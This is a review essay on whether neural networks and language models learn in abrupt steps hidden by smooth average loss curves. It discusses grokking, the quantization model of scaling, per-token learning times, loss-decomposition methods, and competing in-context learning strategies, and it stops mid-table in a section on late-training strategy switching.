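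The change in experts is better evidence of hidden progress than the jumps in benchmark scores. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's score had to rise at about that time. Van der Maas and Molenaar's aligned records of children had the same problem. Li and colleagues also used only ten checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest delay they report is one interval between checkpoints. A low loss on text that the model has seen at most once may be a form of generalisation, so "memorised" may be the wrong word.

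### Would better optimisers or architectures remove the jumps?

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. Much recent work on grokking compares AdamW, a standard optimiser, with Muon, a newer one that evens out each update to change a weight matrix about equally in all directions. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that networks reached 95% accuracy on new examples after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) traces the gain to the evening-out step. It also reports that the ranking of optimisers can reverse depending on whether a network must only reach 95% or also stay there.

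That warning applies to Muon. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), the median network generalised after 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW, although the fastest AdamW run took only 4,000. Both optimisers fitted the training examples within 800 steps, so Muon shortened the delay before generalisation but didn't remove it. None of the Muon settings was fully stable afterwards, and in one run on subtraction, accuracy fell as low as 1.5%.

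The choice of optimiser also affects training outside grokking. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateaus became much longer when they replaced Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, with plain gradient descent. But for ghost points, Dinc and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can make training less stable. They take larger effective steps where the loss is flat, and may overshoot into a region where the network never switches and the slope is zero.

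Changing the architecture can do more, because it can remove one of the parts that must be learned together. Olsson and colleagues' change to the keys, for example, removed the need for a separate previous-token head. Two of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained on parity had no plateau. Both had at least 100 hidden units, each of which raised its input to a power equal to the number of relevant bits, so the products the task requires were available from the start.

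Such gains tend to be specific to a task. Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned way of mixing positions, learned their artificial parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on their other artificial task, the coloured cells. Giving a transformer more attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, which carry a running memory, did worse than a transformer on both.

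More data can close the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones without making learning gradual. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough sums, the two losses fell together, but the drop was still sharp and came only after a number of epochs.

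## How do many abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve?

A language model's loss curve averages over a huge number of tokens, and the model learns to predict different tokens at different times, so the average can fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly. Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, because they usually plotted the average performance of a group.

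### Group averages in animal and human learning

Suppose 100 animals learn a task over 50 sessions, and in each session two more of them jump from 0% to 80% correct. The group average rises steadily by 1.6 percentage points a session. Halfway through, the average is 40%, a score that no individual animal gets. On the abruptness measure, the group scores 1.6, while an animal that jumps halfway through scores about 0.03.

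As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, the psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so it generally cannot show what form individual learning takes. The problem is worst when learners have to discover a rule, because each may do so suddenly but at a different time. *Slow or sudden*, a review of this debate, finds similar complaints in the 1930s, which had little effect because most researchers moved on to studying many small animals at once and averaging the results.

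In 2004 C. R. Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam reexamined individual records from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. They concluded that averaging across animals had produced the familiar gradual learning curve, and that single animals usually changed abruptly, often almost in a step. Justin Harris followed their suggestion to fit a curve to each rat separately. He found that the rats often began to respond only after a delay, but that their responses then increased fairly gradually.

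Averaging also hides changes in human learning. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements in each. Averages of such curves look like one smooth power law, but several power laws joined end to end fitted the individual curves significantly better, even after a correction for the extra flexibility. Performance typically dipped briefly at each join and then rose above its earlier level, possibly because people were switching strategies. *Revisiting Hebb*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about experiments on memory for repeated lists, nearly all of which find gradual improvement on average.

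Individual records are noisy, so Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between risks. A language model's loss curve comes from only one learner, so it resembles Siegler's addition times, which averaged over different strategies used by the same children.

### The quantization model

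Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why the loss of language models falls so regularly. They propose that a model learns indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A model has either learned a skill or not.
- Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
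- The frequencies with which text calls for each skill follow a power law.

If the skills are numbered from the most to the least common, the share of tokens that need skill k is

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α),

where α is a positive number and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of a, plus b − a for every token that needs a later skill. The sum of k^−(1+α) over all k greater than n is close to the area under the same curve, n^−α/α. So

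L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(1+α)).

The part of the loss that training can remove falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills. With α = 0.4, each doubling of n cuts this part of the loss by 24%.

The formula also gives the size of each step, since skill n removes a fraction of about α/n of the remaining loss. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill removes about 4% and the thousandth removes 0.04%. A skill that saves 5 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the aggregate loss by 0.0005 nats. If losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over one Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens would vary by about 0.002 nats from batch to batch by chance alone, four times the size of the step.

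Two further assumptions relate the number of skills to model size and training steps. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to model size, and the removable loss falls as (model size)^(−α). If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, a model learns skill n after a time proportional to n^(1+α), and the removable loss falls as (training steps)^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.4, this is (training steps)^(−0.29).

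Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that meets the assumptions. It combines 500 parity problems of the kind that Barak and colleagues used, each of which depends on three of 100 bits. Another 500 bits indicate which problem to solve, and the frequencies of the problems follow a power law. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the average loss roughly followed a power law. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that text has the same structure.

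They then recorded the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The results fit the simple version of the theory poorly. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. If each token were either solved or unsolved, the losses should also form two clusters, but they did not.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They call these tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and tokens that depend on one skill monogenic. The suggestion is plausible, since predicting a word may require knowledge of grammar, topic and facts. It also makes the theory much harder to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth fall in the loss on a token.

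### Steps in parity tasks

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much smoother the average loss curve is than the curves for individual tasks. They trained a small network on 64 parity tasks with two relevant bits each, where the most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

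The network tended to learn frequent tasks first. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the tasks were learned exactly in order of frequency. In four repeats with different starting weights or different assignments of frequencies to tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.77 to −0.63. Frequency therefore strongly affects the order of learning but does not fully determine it, even when all the tasks are nominally equal in complexity.

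Minniti and colleagues therefore include the difficulty of each skill in the theory. In their account, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the skill's frequency and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. They tested this with pairs of tasks in which one built on the other. When the more complex task was 1.1 times as frequent as the simpler one, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 cases. When the complex task was five times as frequent, the network learned it first in 73 of 96 cases, apparently by a direct route that skipped the simpler task. The assumption that skills are learned in one fixed order therefore holds only for a given mix of data.

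Another experiment used an artificial equivalent of a polygenic token. Each answer was the NAND of two hidden values, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. One value was private to the task and the other was shared with seven other tasks. A network that knows neither value can only learn that the answer is 1 three times in four, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. A network that knows one value is certain of the answer if that value is 0 and has to guess if that value is 1, for an average loss of 0.5 bits.

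On one such task, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits around step 750, when the network learned the private value. It stayed there until the network learned the shared value, around step 12,550, and then dropped close to zero. Minniti and colleagues note that this result comes from one run on one task, and that a loss at the predicted levels does not prove that the network computes the two values separately.

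### When language models learn each token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (June 2026), Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real text. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in context across more than 110 training runs, using models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters trained on 1 to 300 billion tokens. They wanted to know whether the power law in the aggregate loss comes from the training process as a whole, from power laws in the losses on single tokens, or from differences in when the model learns each token.

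Their examples favour the differences in timing. The loss on a token typically stayed high, fell within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off, which is not the shape of a power law. The same token also fell at about the same time in three runs with different seeds, which it would not do if chance events in training set the timing. (In Pythia models, by contrast, the time at which a model learned to copy varied widely with the seed.)

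Wang and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token. The slope of that curve is a bump, which they call a learning pulse, centred on the token's learning time τ. The distribution of learning times over all tokens, p(τ), is the learning-time spectrum. If all pulses have roughly the same shape g, the speed at which the aggregate loss falls at time t is

speed(t) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

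The loss falls fast when the model is learning many tokens at once, although the width of the pulses smooths this relationship slightly. The spectrum approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Combined with a single average pulse, it closely reproduced the fall in the aggregate loss of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The same method worked for loss plotted against the amount of data or the size of the model. In four small models with different mixtures of data or ways of dividing text into tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 96–99% of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

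Part of this agreement is automatic, because the average of the fits must follow the average loss if each fitted curve follows its own token closely. Replacing every pulse with an average one also barely changes the total if pulses are narrow compared with the time over which the spectrum changes. The result still rules out every token improving slowly throughout training, because the pulses would then be wide and overlapping, and the spectrum would not determine the shape of the total.

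The learning times also follow a plausible order, which they would not if the fits were picking up noise. On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and web pages first, then mathematics, then code. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that required a long context.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They trained a model of 290 million parameters, estimated learning times for a billion tokens, and ranked texts by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they trained again from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. Learning times are therefore useful for choosing data, but this doesn't show that learning is abrupt, because well-timed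 data could also help a model that learns gradually. A second scheme gave a similar gain of about 12%. It predicted the loss on each whole text with a smooth power law, which is possible because even a single text contains enough tokens to hide the steps.

### Breakthroughs within the loss on one token

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on one token is an average of a kind. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method to split it further, called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It divides up each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. It works as follows:

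1. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply and which is at right angles to all those they have already chosen. In their arithmetic experiment they added one direction every 200 steps, 50 in total.
2. They discard directions along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run, since the weights were probably only oscillating along them.
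3. For each token, each remaining direction and each interval of 20 steps, they estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the loss.
4. They add up these changes to get one curve per token and direction, and drop the tokens that got worse along that direction.
5. For each direction separately, they group tokens whose curves have similar shapes, and look at what the tokens in a group have in common.

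The estimate in step 3 is sd + ½cd², where s is the slope of the token's loss along the direction, c is its curvature and d is the distance the weights moved. If the slope is −2, the curvature 10 and the distance 0.03, the movement lowers the loss by about 0.056 nats. If movement along another direction raises the loss on the same token by 0.05 nats in the same interval, the ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.006 nats.

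The researchers trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285 = 632, the model has to carry a 1 into both the tens and the hundreds. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by their digit position in the answer, but not by whether they required a carry. Even in the best group, only 51% of the tokens required one, which is close to chance because with random numbers the tens digit needs a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit just under half the time. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best group required a carry, compared with 79% for an earlier method that assigns loss changes to single weights.

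POLCA also found far more hidden breakthroughs, which Kangaslahti and colleagues define as those that begin after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They found one in 36% of the POLCA groups, compared with 2% for the method based on single weights and none for ordinary loss curves. The 97% figure deserves some caution because it describes the best of many groups, and a method that re-sorts the tokens for each direction has more chances to produce a pure one. But one of the top two directions already gave a group with 90% carries.

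In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions the researchers kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one group and rose for another. The first group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the second contained similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. An average over both groups would show much less change than either group alone. The researchers chose the final descriptions by hand, and the method needs frequent checkpoints, which has so far limited it to small models.

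### Jumps on single problems in reinforcement learning

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. It learns nothing from a problem it never solves, which suggests that progress on a hard problem should be slow at first and then fast.

A very simple model makes the point. Suppose a single adjustable number z sets the chance of solving one problem, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and training moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. In suitable units of time,

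dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

A problem that the model initially solves 1% of the time reaches a 50% success rate at t = 108, and one that it initially solves 0.1% of the time reaches 50% at t = 1,013. In both cases the rise from 10% to 90% takes 27 units, so the abruptness is 0.25 for the easier problem and 0.03 for the harder one. Across many problems with different starting rates, the jumps would come at very different times, so the average reward would climb gradually.

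Published reward curves are usually averages over many questions. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared three systems: a bare network of states with trainable transition probabilities, a 14,000-parameter transformer that solved sliding puzzles, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. In all three, the average reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly. They warn that the curve for a single question can look very different, so one can infer little from the average about how models learn individual problems.

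Their theory also predicts sudden drops in success on some problems. When the solutions to two problems pass through the same intermediate step but need different next steps, the two compete, and training eventually makes one next step almost certain and nearly eliminates the other. Success on one problem could then jump while success on the other collapses, with little effect on the average. Confirming these sudden gains or drops would require measuring the success rate on each problem at many checkpoints, so there is less evidence for them than for abrupt changes in the loss on single tokens.

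### Does an S-shaped curve show a discrete mechanism?

Wang and colleagues use the S-shaped curve because it is a convenient way to locate the main drop, and they don't claim that learning follows that exact formula. This caution is necessary because two weights multiplied together produce an S-shaped curve even though both change continuously, so a good fit is compatible with skills that grow gradually.

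The choice of axis can also produce an S-shaped curve. Exponential decay is fastest at the start and has no plateau, but on a logarithmic time axis it looks flat, then drops, then flattens again. The middle 80% of the drop spans a 22-fold increase in time. A researcher who fits S-shaped curves on such an axis will find "learning events" even in simple exponential decay.

An S-shaped curve described the responses of each of Harris's rats well. So did a model in which the strength of learning grows exponentially from the first trial, but the rat starts to respond only when that strength passes a threshold. The two models differ in what happens before the first response, so a good fit to the responses alone cannot show which is right.

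Scoring creates a similar problem. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that marking each action as either right or wrong can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one. This problem applies to accuracy and to rewards of 0 or 1, but not to the loss on a token, which is continuous.

A single S-shaped curve can also be a poor summary of a token whose loss falls in several separate drops. If the loss falls by equal amounts at training steps 1,000 and 12,000, the best-fitting curve may be centred somewhere between the two, when the model was learning nothing about that token.

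Minniti and colleagues tested discreteness more directly, in a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each word and each stretch of training, they estimated how much the changes in each layer helped the model predict that word. They then tried to reproduce these estimates with a handful of components, each of which either applied to a word or didn't. These all-or-nothing components accounted for 45–53% of the variation on held-out examples, depending on the layer. The same number of components accounted for 75–79% when they could take graded and negative values. This suggests that on-off skills capture much of what the model learns but leave out a substantial part.

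### Smooth theories of the same power laws

A power law in the aggregate loss does not show that learning happens in steps either. Novikov starts from a model in which a learner masters a situation the first time it comes up. If situation k turns up on a share p_k of occasions, the chance that it has not come up after t occasions is about e^(−p_k t), and the expected share of situations still to master is

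Σ p_k e^(−p_k t).

With power-law frequencies, this sum falls as a power of t, with the same exponent, α/(1+α), as in the quantization model. Now suppose instead that the error is a sum of many components that all shrink exponentially from the start, at different rates, which is a standard description of training near a minimum of the loss. If the rates follow the same power law and each component's size is proportional to its rate, the total error is given by the same sum, term for term. A theory with only sudden changes and a theory with only gradual ones therefore predict the same average curve.

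Novikov adds another route to a smooth curve. If learners improve exponentially at rates that follow a gamma distribution across learners, their average follows a power law. He concludes that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from the shape of its learning curve, which mainly reflects how often different situations occur. The conclusion is sound for averages, but it leaves out the evidence from single examples. A component that shrinks exponentially from the start has no plateau, but the single-token losses that Wang and colleagues recorded do. Those losses are evidence against that simple smooth theory, though not against gradual growth of several interdependent parts.

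Theories in which learning happens in steps also disagree about where the power law comes from. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes training as a series of escapes from traps, each behind a barrier. If barrier heights follow an exponential distribution, so that high barriers are rare, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, then the waiting times follow a power law, even if the frequencies of skills do not.

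Most of these theories hold that the mix of tasks shapes the curve, and an experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally frequent. It learned the short ones first and the long ones last, and the average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of a power law.

Measured exponents are also weak evidence of the mechanism behind a curve. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on data that should have given an exponent of 0.167 and measured 0.183 over the range they selected. When they split that range in two, the earlier half gave 0.188 and the later half 0.107. They state that a scaling curve alone cannot establish the mechanism that produced it.

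### When a step shows in the total

The quantization model implies that a few early steps should be visible. A model learns skill k at a time proportional to k^(1+α), so the wait for the next skill is about (1+α)/k of the time already elapsed. Neighbouring drops merge once each one lasts longer than that wait. If every drop has an abruptness of 0.1, meaning it lasts a tenth as long as the training before it, and α is 0.4, this happens at about the fourteenth skill. From then on the model is always learning several skills at once, so the total loss falls smoothly even though each change is sudden compared with the training before it.

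Later in training, an unusually large step can be visible in the loss curve. A skill that improves predictions by 0.5 nats on one token in ten lowers the aggregate loss by 0.05 nats. This is 100 times the effect of the rare skill that improves predictions by 5 nats on one token in 10,000.

Many small drops in loss can also be visible in the loss curve if they happen together. Suppose 200 skills each lower the loss by 0.0005 nats. If they arrive evenly over 100,000 training steps, the loss falls by 0.001 nats every 1,000 steps, which is too little to notice. If all 200 arrive within the same 1,000 steps, it falls by 0.1 nats. The most likely reason for skills to arrive together is that they share a component, like the value that eight of Minniti and colleagues' tasks had in common. Induction heads leave a bump in the loss curve because they meet both conditions.

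A large change can stay hidden in the overall loss if it improves predictions of some tokens and worsens others, as the two groups of noun phrases show. A visible drop in the loss can also occur without a new skill. For example, lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss on many kinds of token at once because the weights fluctuate less. To judge whether a new skill caused a drop, researchers can check whether the drop coincides with a change in the training settings and whether it is concentrated on tokens that a particular mechanism would help predict.

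## Do old and new strategies coexist inside one model?

Sudden changes can produce a smooth curve when performance is averaged over many skills. They can also do so within a single skill, if a new mechanism forms quickly but its share of the model's output grows slowly. Siegler's overlapping waves theory describes a similar pattern in children, who keep using an old strategy long after they discover a better one.

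Suppose an old strategy is right 50% of the time and a new one 95%. If the new strategy produces a share w of the answers, accuracy is

0.5(1 − w) + 0.95w = 0.5 + 0.45w.

Suppose also that the new mechanism goes from 10% to 90% complete in 100 steps around step 1,000, which is an abruptness of 0.1. The mechanism's share of the answers then rises linearly from 0% at step 1,000 to 100% at step 21,000. Accuracy is 54.5% at step 3,000, 72.5% at step 11,000 and 90.5% at step 19,000. The abruptness of the rise in accuracy is 16,000/11,000, or 1.45, which is close to the value for a straight line across all of training.

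This formula assumes that the model uses one strategy for each answer, but a model can also blend strategies within an answer. If the old strategy gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.9, a blend with a share w of the new strategy gives it 0.2 + 0.7w. When there are only two possible answers and the test counts the likelier one as the model's answer, the model switches from wrong to right as w passes about 43%, even if w grows slowly. Slow growth in w can therefore produce a jump on one question and a smooth rise across many questions with different thresholds.

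### Measuring each strategy's share

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) estimated these shares in small transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it, without any change to its weights. The training sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. A model can predict the next state in four ways:

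| | Using single states | Using pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting in the sequence** | Predict the states that have been common so far | Predict the states that have usually followed the current one |
| **Recalling a chain from training** | Recognise the chain by how common each state is | Recognise the chain by which states follow which |

Counting pairs works best on new chains, and recalling a chain by its pairs works best on the training chains. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions to the model's own, and the match was almost exact. In a run with 64 chains, most of the weight moved from counting states to counting pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it began to move slowly to recalling chains by their pairs. In a run with 128 chains, the weights shifted while the loss on the training chains fell smoothly. The shifts had a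 much larger effect on new chains, and Park and colleagues could predict that effect from weights fitted on the training chains alone.

A good fit to the outputs does not prove that the model contains four mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) disabled one connection at a time in models trained on the same kind of task. Models that counted pairs used an induction head. Models that recalled chains by their pairs also attended to the previous state in the first layer, but their second layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain. Replacing this summary with one from another chain's sequence made the model predict according to the other chain. The two strategies therefore use different mechanisms that share the first-layer step.

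Some of these mechanisms formed abruptly and others gradually. With many chains, models moved abruptly from counting states to counting pairs. With few chains, they moved gradually from recognising chains by single states to recognising them by pairs. With an intermediate number of chains, they abruptly learned to count pairs, then gradually shifted to recalling chains.

Gibson and colleagues explain which strategy wins with a simple mixture,

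p = ϑp_a + (1 − ϑ)p_b,

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities that two strategies give to the correct next state. Training raises ϑ if strategy a is doing better. It also improves a in proportion to ϑ and b in proportion to 1 − ϑ, so at ϑ = 0.9 the leader gets nine times as much weight in learning. A small early lead can then decide the outcome, even if the other strategy would have been better in the end.

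The researchers tested this explanation near the threshold of about 94 chains, below which models learned to recall chains without first learning induction. Of 64 runs that differed only in their seed, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up recall by labeling each chain in the model's input raised it about tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that the strategy a model develops first depends on how quickly it learns each one, at least in two-layer models.

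### How fast one strategy takes over

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for the takeover. They compared a strategy that memorises the training tasks with one that generalises to new tasks. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks but is more complex, and they assume that training favours simple solutions until enough evidence accumulates against them. After N training steps, the memorising strategy's share is

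w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

Here ΔL is how much lower its loss is, C is a penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each strategy's complexity by how small a file they could compress it into. They fitted only three numbers across 11 training runs, and the formula closely predicted the models' outputs. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average.

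The formula allows both slow and abrupt takeovers. With invented values of α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and a complexity penalty of C = 10, memorising reaches a 50% share at step 10,000. It goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 6,100 and 14,900. Dividing the length of that transition by the step at which the share reaches 50% gives an abruptness of 0.88, where lower values mean a more abrupt takeover. If C is 100, memorising reaches 50% at step 1,000,000 and the abruptness is 0.09. A larger complexity penalty therefore makes the takeover later and more abrupt relative to the training before it.

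### Strategies that compete while sharing parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied two strategies that help each other as well as compete. They adapted the task from their earlier clamping experiments, in which a two-layer transformer labels a handwritten character after seeing two labelled ones. This time each of 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, and the final picture was a different drawing of one of the two characters. The model could therefore answer in two ways:

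- **Copying:** find the matching character in the example and copy the label beside it.
- **Constrained recall:** remember the character's label from training and choose it from the two labels shown.

Both strategies give the right answer during training, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the model is using. Singh and colleagues therefore tested the model with swapped labels. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The test shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for the label of X. Copying gives 25 and constrained recall gives 24. Early in training, the model mostly copied. From about 3 million to 20 million training examples, both strategies were present, but the model relied increasingly on constrained recall, which eventually replaced copying almost completely.

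To find out which part of the model drove the change, the researchers transplanted layers between checkpoints. Putting the second layer from the final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Putting the first layer from an early checkpoint into later ones made them behave like the early checkpoint. The second layer therefore did much the same job in both strategies, and the first layer determined which strategy the model used. The first layer's heads initially attended to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, and later mainly to the current token.

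The shared second layer also helps explain why copying appears at all, even though recall eventually replaces it. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels between examples, so that only copying could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a finished model that used recall. That layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, so they repeated the experiment with models that had never been able to copy. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into that training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

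They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of its vectors and every target set to 1, the loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

Copying depends on a, b and c, and recall depends on d, b and c, so progress on b and c helps both. The last term penalises having both a and d. The constant μ gives recall the long-run advantage. If μ is 0.1, perfect copying without recall leaves a loss of 0.1, while perfect recall without copying leaves none. In the full model, d takes longer to learn than a because it is a longer vector, so copying can rise first and then fade.

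Singh and colleagues chose these features to reproduce what they had already seen, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence. But the model also predicts that copying should last if μ is zero, meaning that copying works as well as recall. To test this, they made copying easier by making the matching picture identical to the final one instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

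Some evidence suggests that language models reuse parts in a similar way. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, which form a compact internal description of the task. Many of these heads started as induction heads. A researcher who tracked only such a head's induction score would see the old mechanism fade but not the more complex one that replaced it.

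### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A model may also lack a single strategy that could take over. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models do simple arithmetic. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, here 158, and together they are usually enough to make the model choose it. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

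Adding neurons one at a time over training would improve a model gradually if each made a small contribution, even if each neuron appeared suddenly. As an invented example, suppose the right answer's score starts 2.5 below that of the only other answer, and each added neuron raises it by 0.5. The model converts scores to probabilities so that the odds between two answers are e raised to the difference in their scores. The right answer would then have a probability of 8% with none of these neurons, 50% with five and 92% with ten.

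Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by removing all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that type's rule should apply, and fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant? (2026)* reports that removing arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic but has comparatively little effect on many other abilities.

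In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons that make up the final bag of arithmetic rules accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, they accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of all the arithmetic rules. Removing the relevant neurons badly damaged arithmetic at every checkpoint, so Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the model was replacing an earlier, unrelated method. However, they started at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so they could have missed a method the model used earlier. Their checkpoints were also 10,000 steps apart, too far apart to show how suddenly each neuron took on its role.

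### Does a model learn language skills one after another?

In developmental psychology, a fixed order of learning can look like evidence for stages. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested whether language models learn skills in a fixed order and whether they finish one skill before starting the next. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 with different seeds and gave them 96 language tests every 100 steps. Most tests compared the probability of a correct sentence with that of a similar incorrect one.

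The models ended up above chance on 64 tests and learned them in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between any two models. The researchers also compared three of the skills with records of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then sentences with relative clauses, such as "the boy that I saw sang". Of the 48 models, 46 learned matching tests of verb agreement in the same order.

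The shared order does not show that either group learned in stages. Suppose skill A rises steadily from 50% at step 0 to 90% at step 1,000, and the pass mark is 70%. If skill B stays at 50% until step 1,000 and then rises at the same rate, it passes at step 1,500. If B instead rises steadily from 50% at step 0 to 90% at step 3,000, it also passes at step 1,500. At step 750, B is at 50% in the first case and 60% in the second, but a record of passes and failures would not show the difference. The children's records showed only whether each kind of sentence appeared in a sample of speech.

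Evanson and colleagues had the models' full scores, which supported parallel learning. In the early, middle and late groups of skills, 95% of tests improved within the first 300 steps, though at different rates.

But an early rise in a score may come from a different strategy than the one the test is meant to measure. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", instead of the subject, "cat". This shortcut fails when one noun is singular and the other plural. When such sentences contained relative clauses, the 48 models never did better than chance, even though their overall score on relative clauses did. So the early improvement shows that the scores rose in parallel, but not that the models were learning all the grammatical rules at once. A version of GPT-2 trained on far more text got more than 75% of the difficult sentences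 right.

### Switching back and forth late in training

In most of the examples so far, one strategy replaced another only once. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that large models can switch back and forth between strategies. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) on prompts that offer a shortcut. In one test, the answers to a series of easy sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last sum breaks the pattern. For example, if the last sum is 68 − 60 and comes right after an answer of 3, a model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that calculates answers 8.

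OLMo 3 32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the prompt gave about 90 facts about Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens on, the model identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

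Wen and colleagues tested several rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
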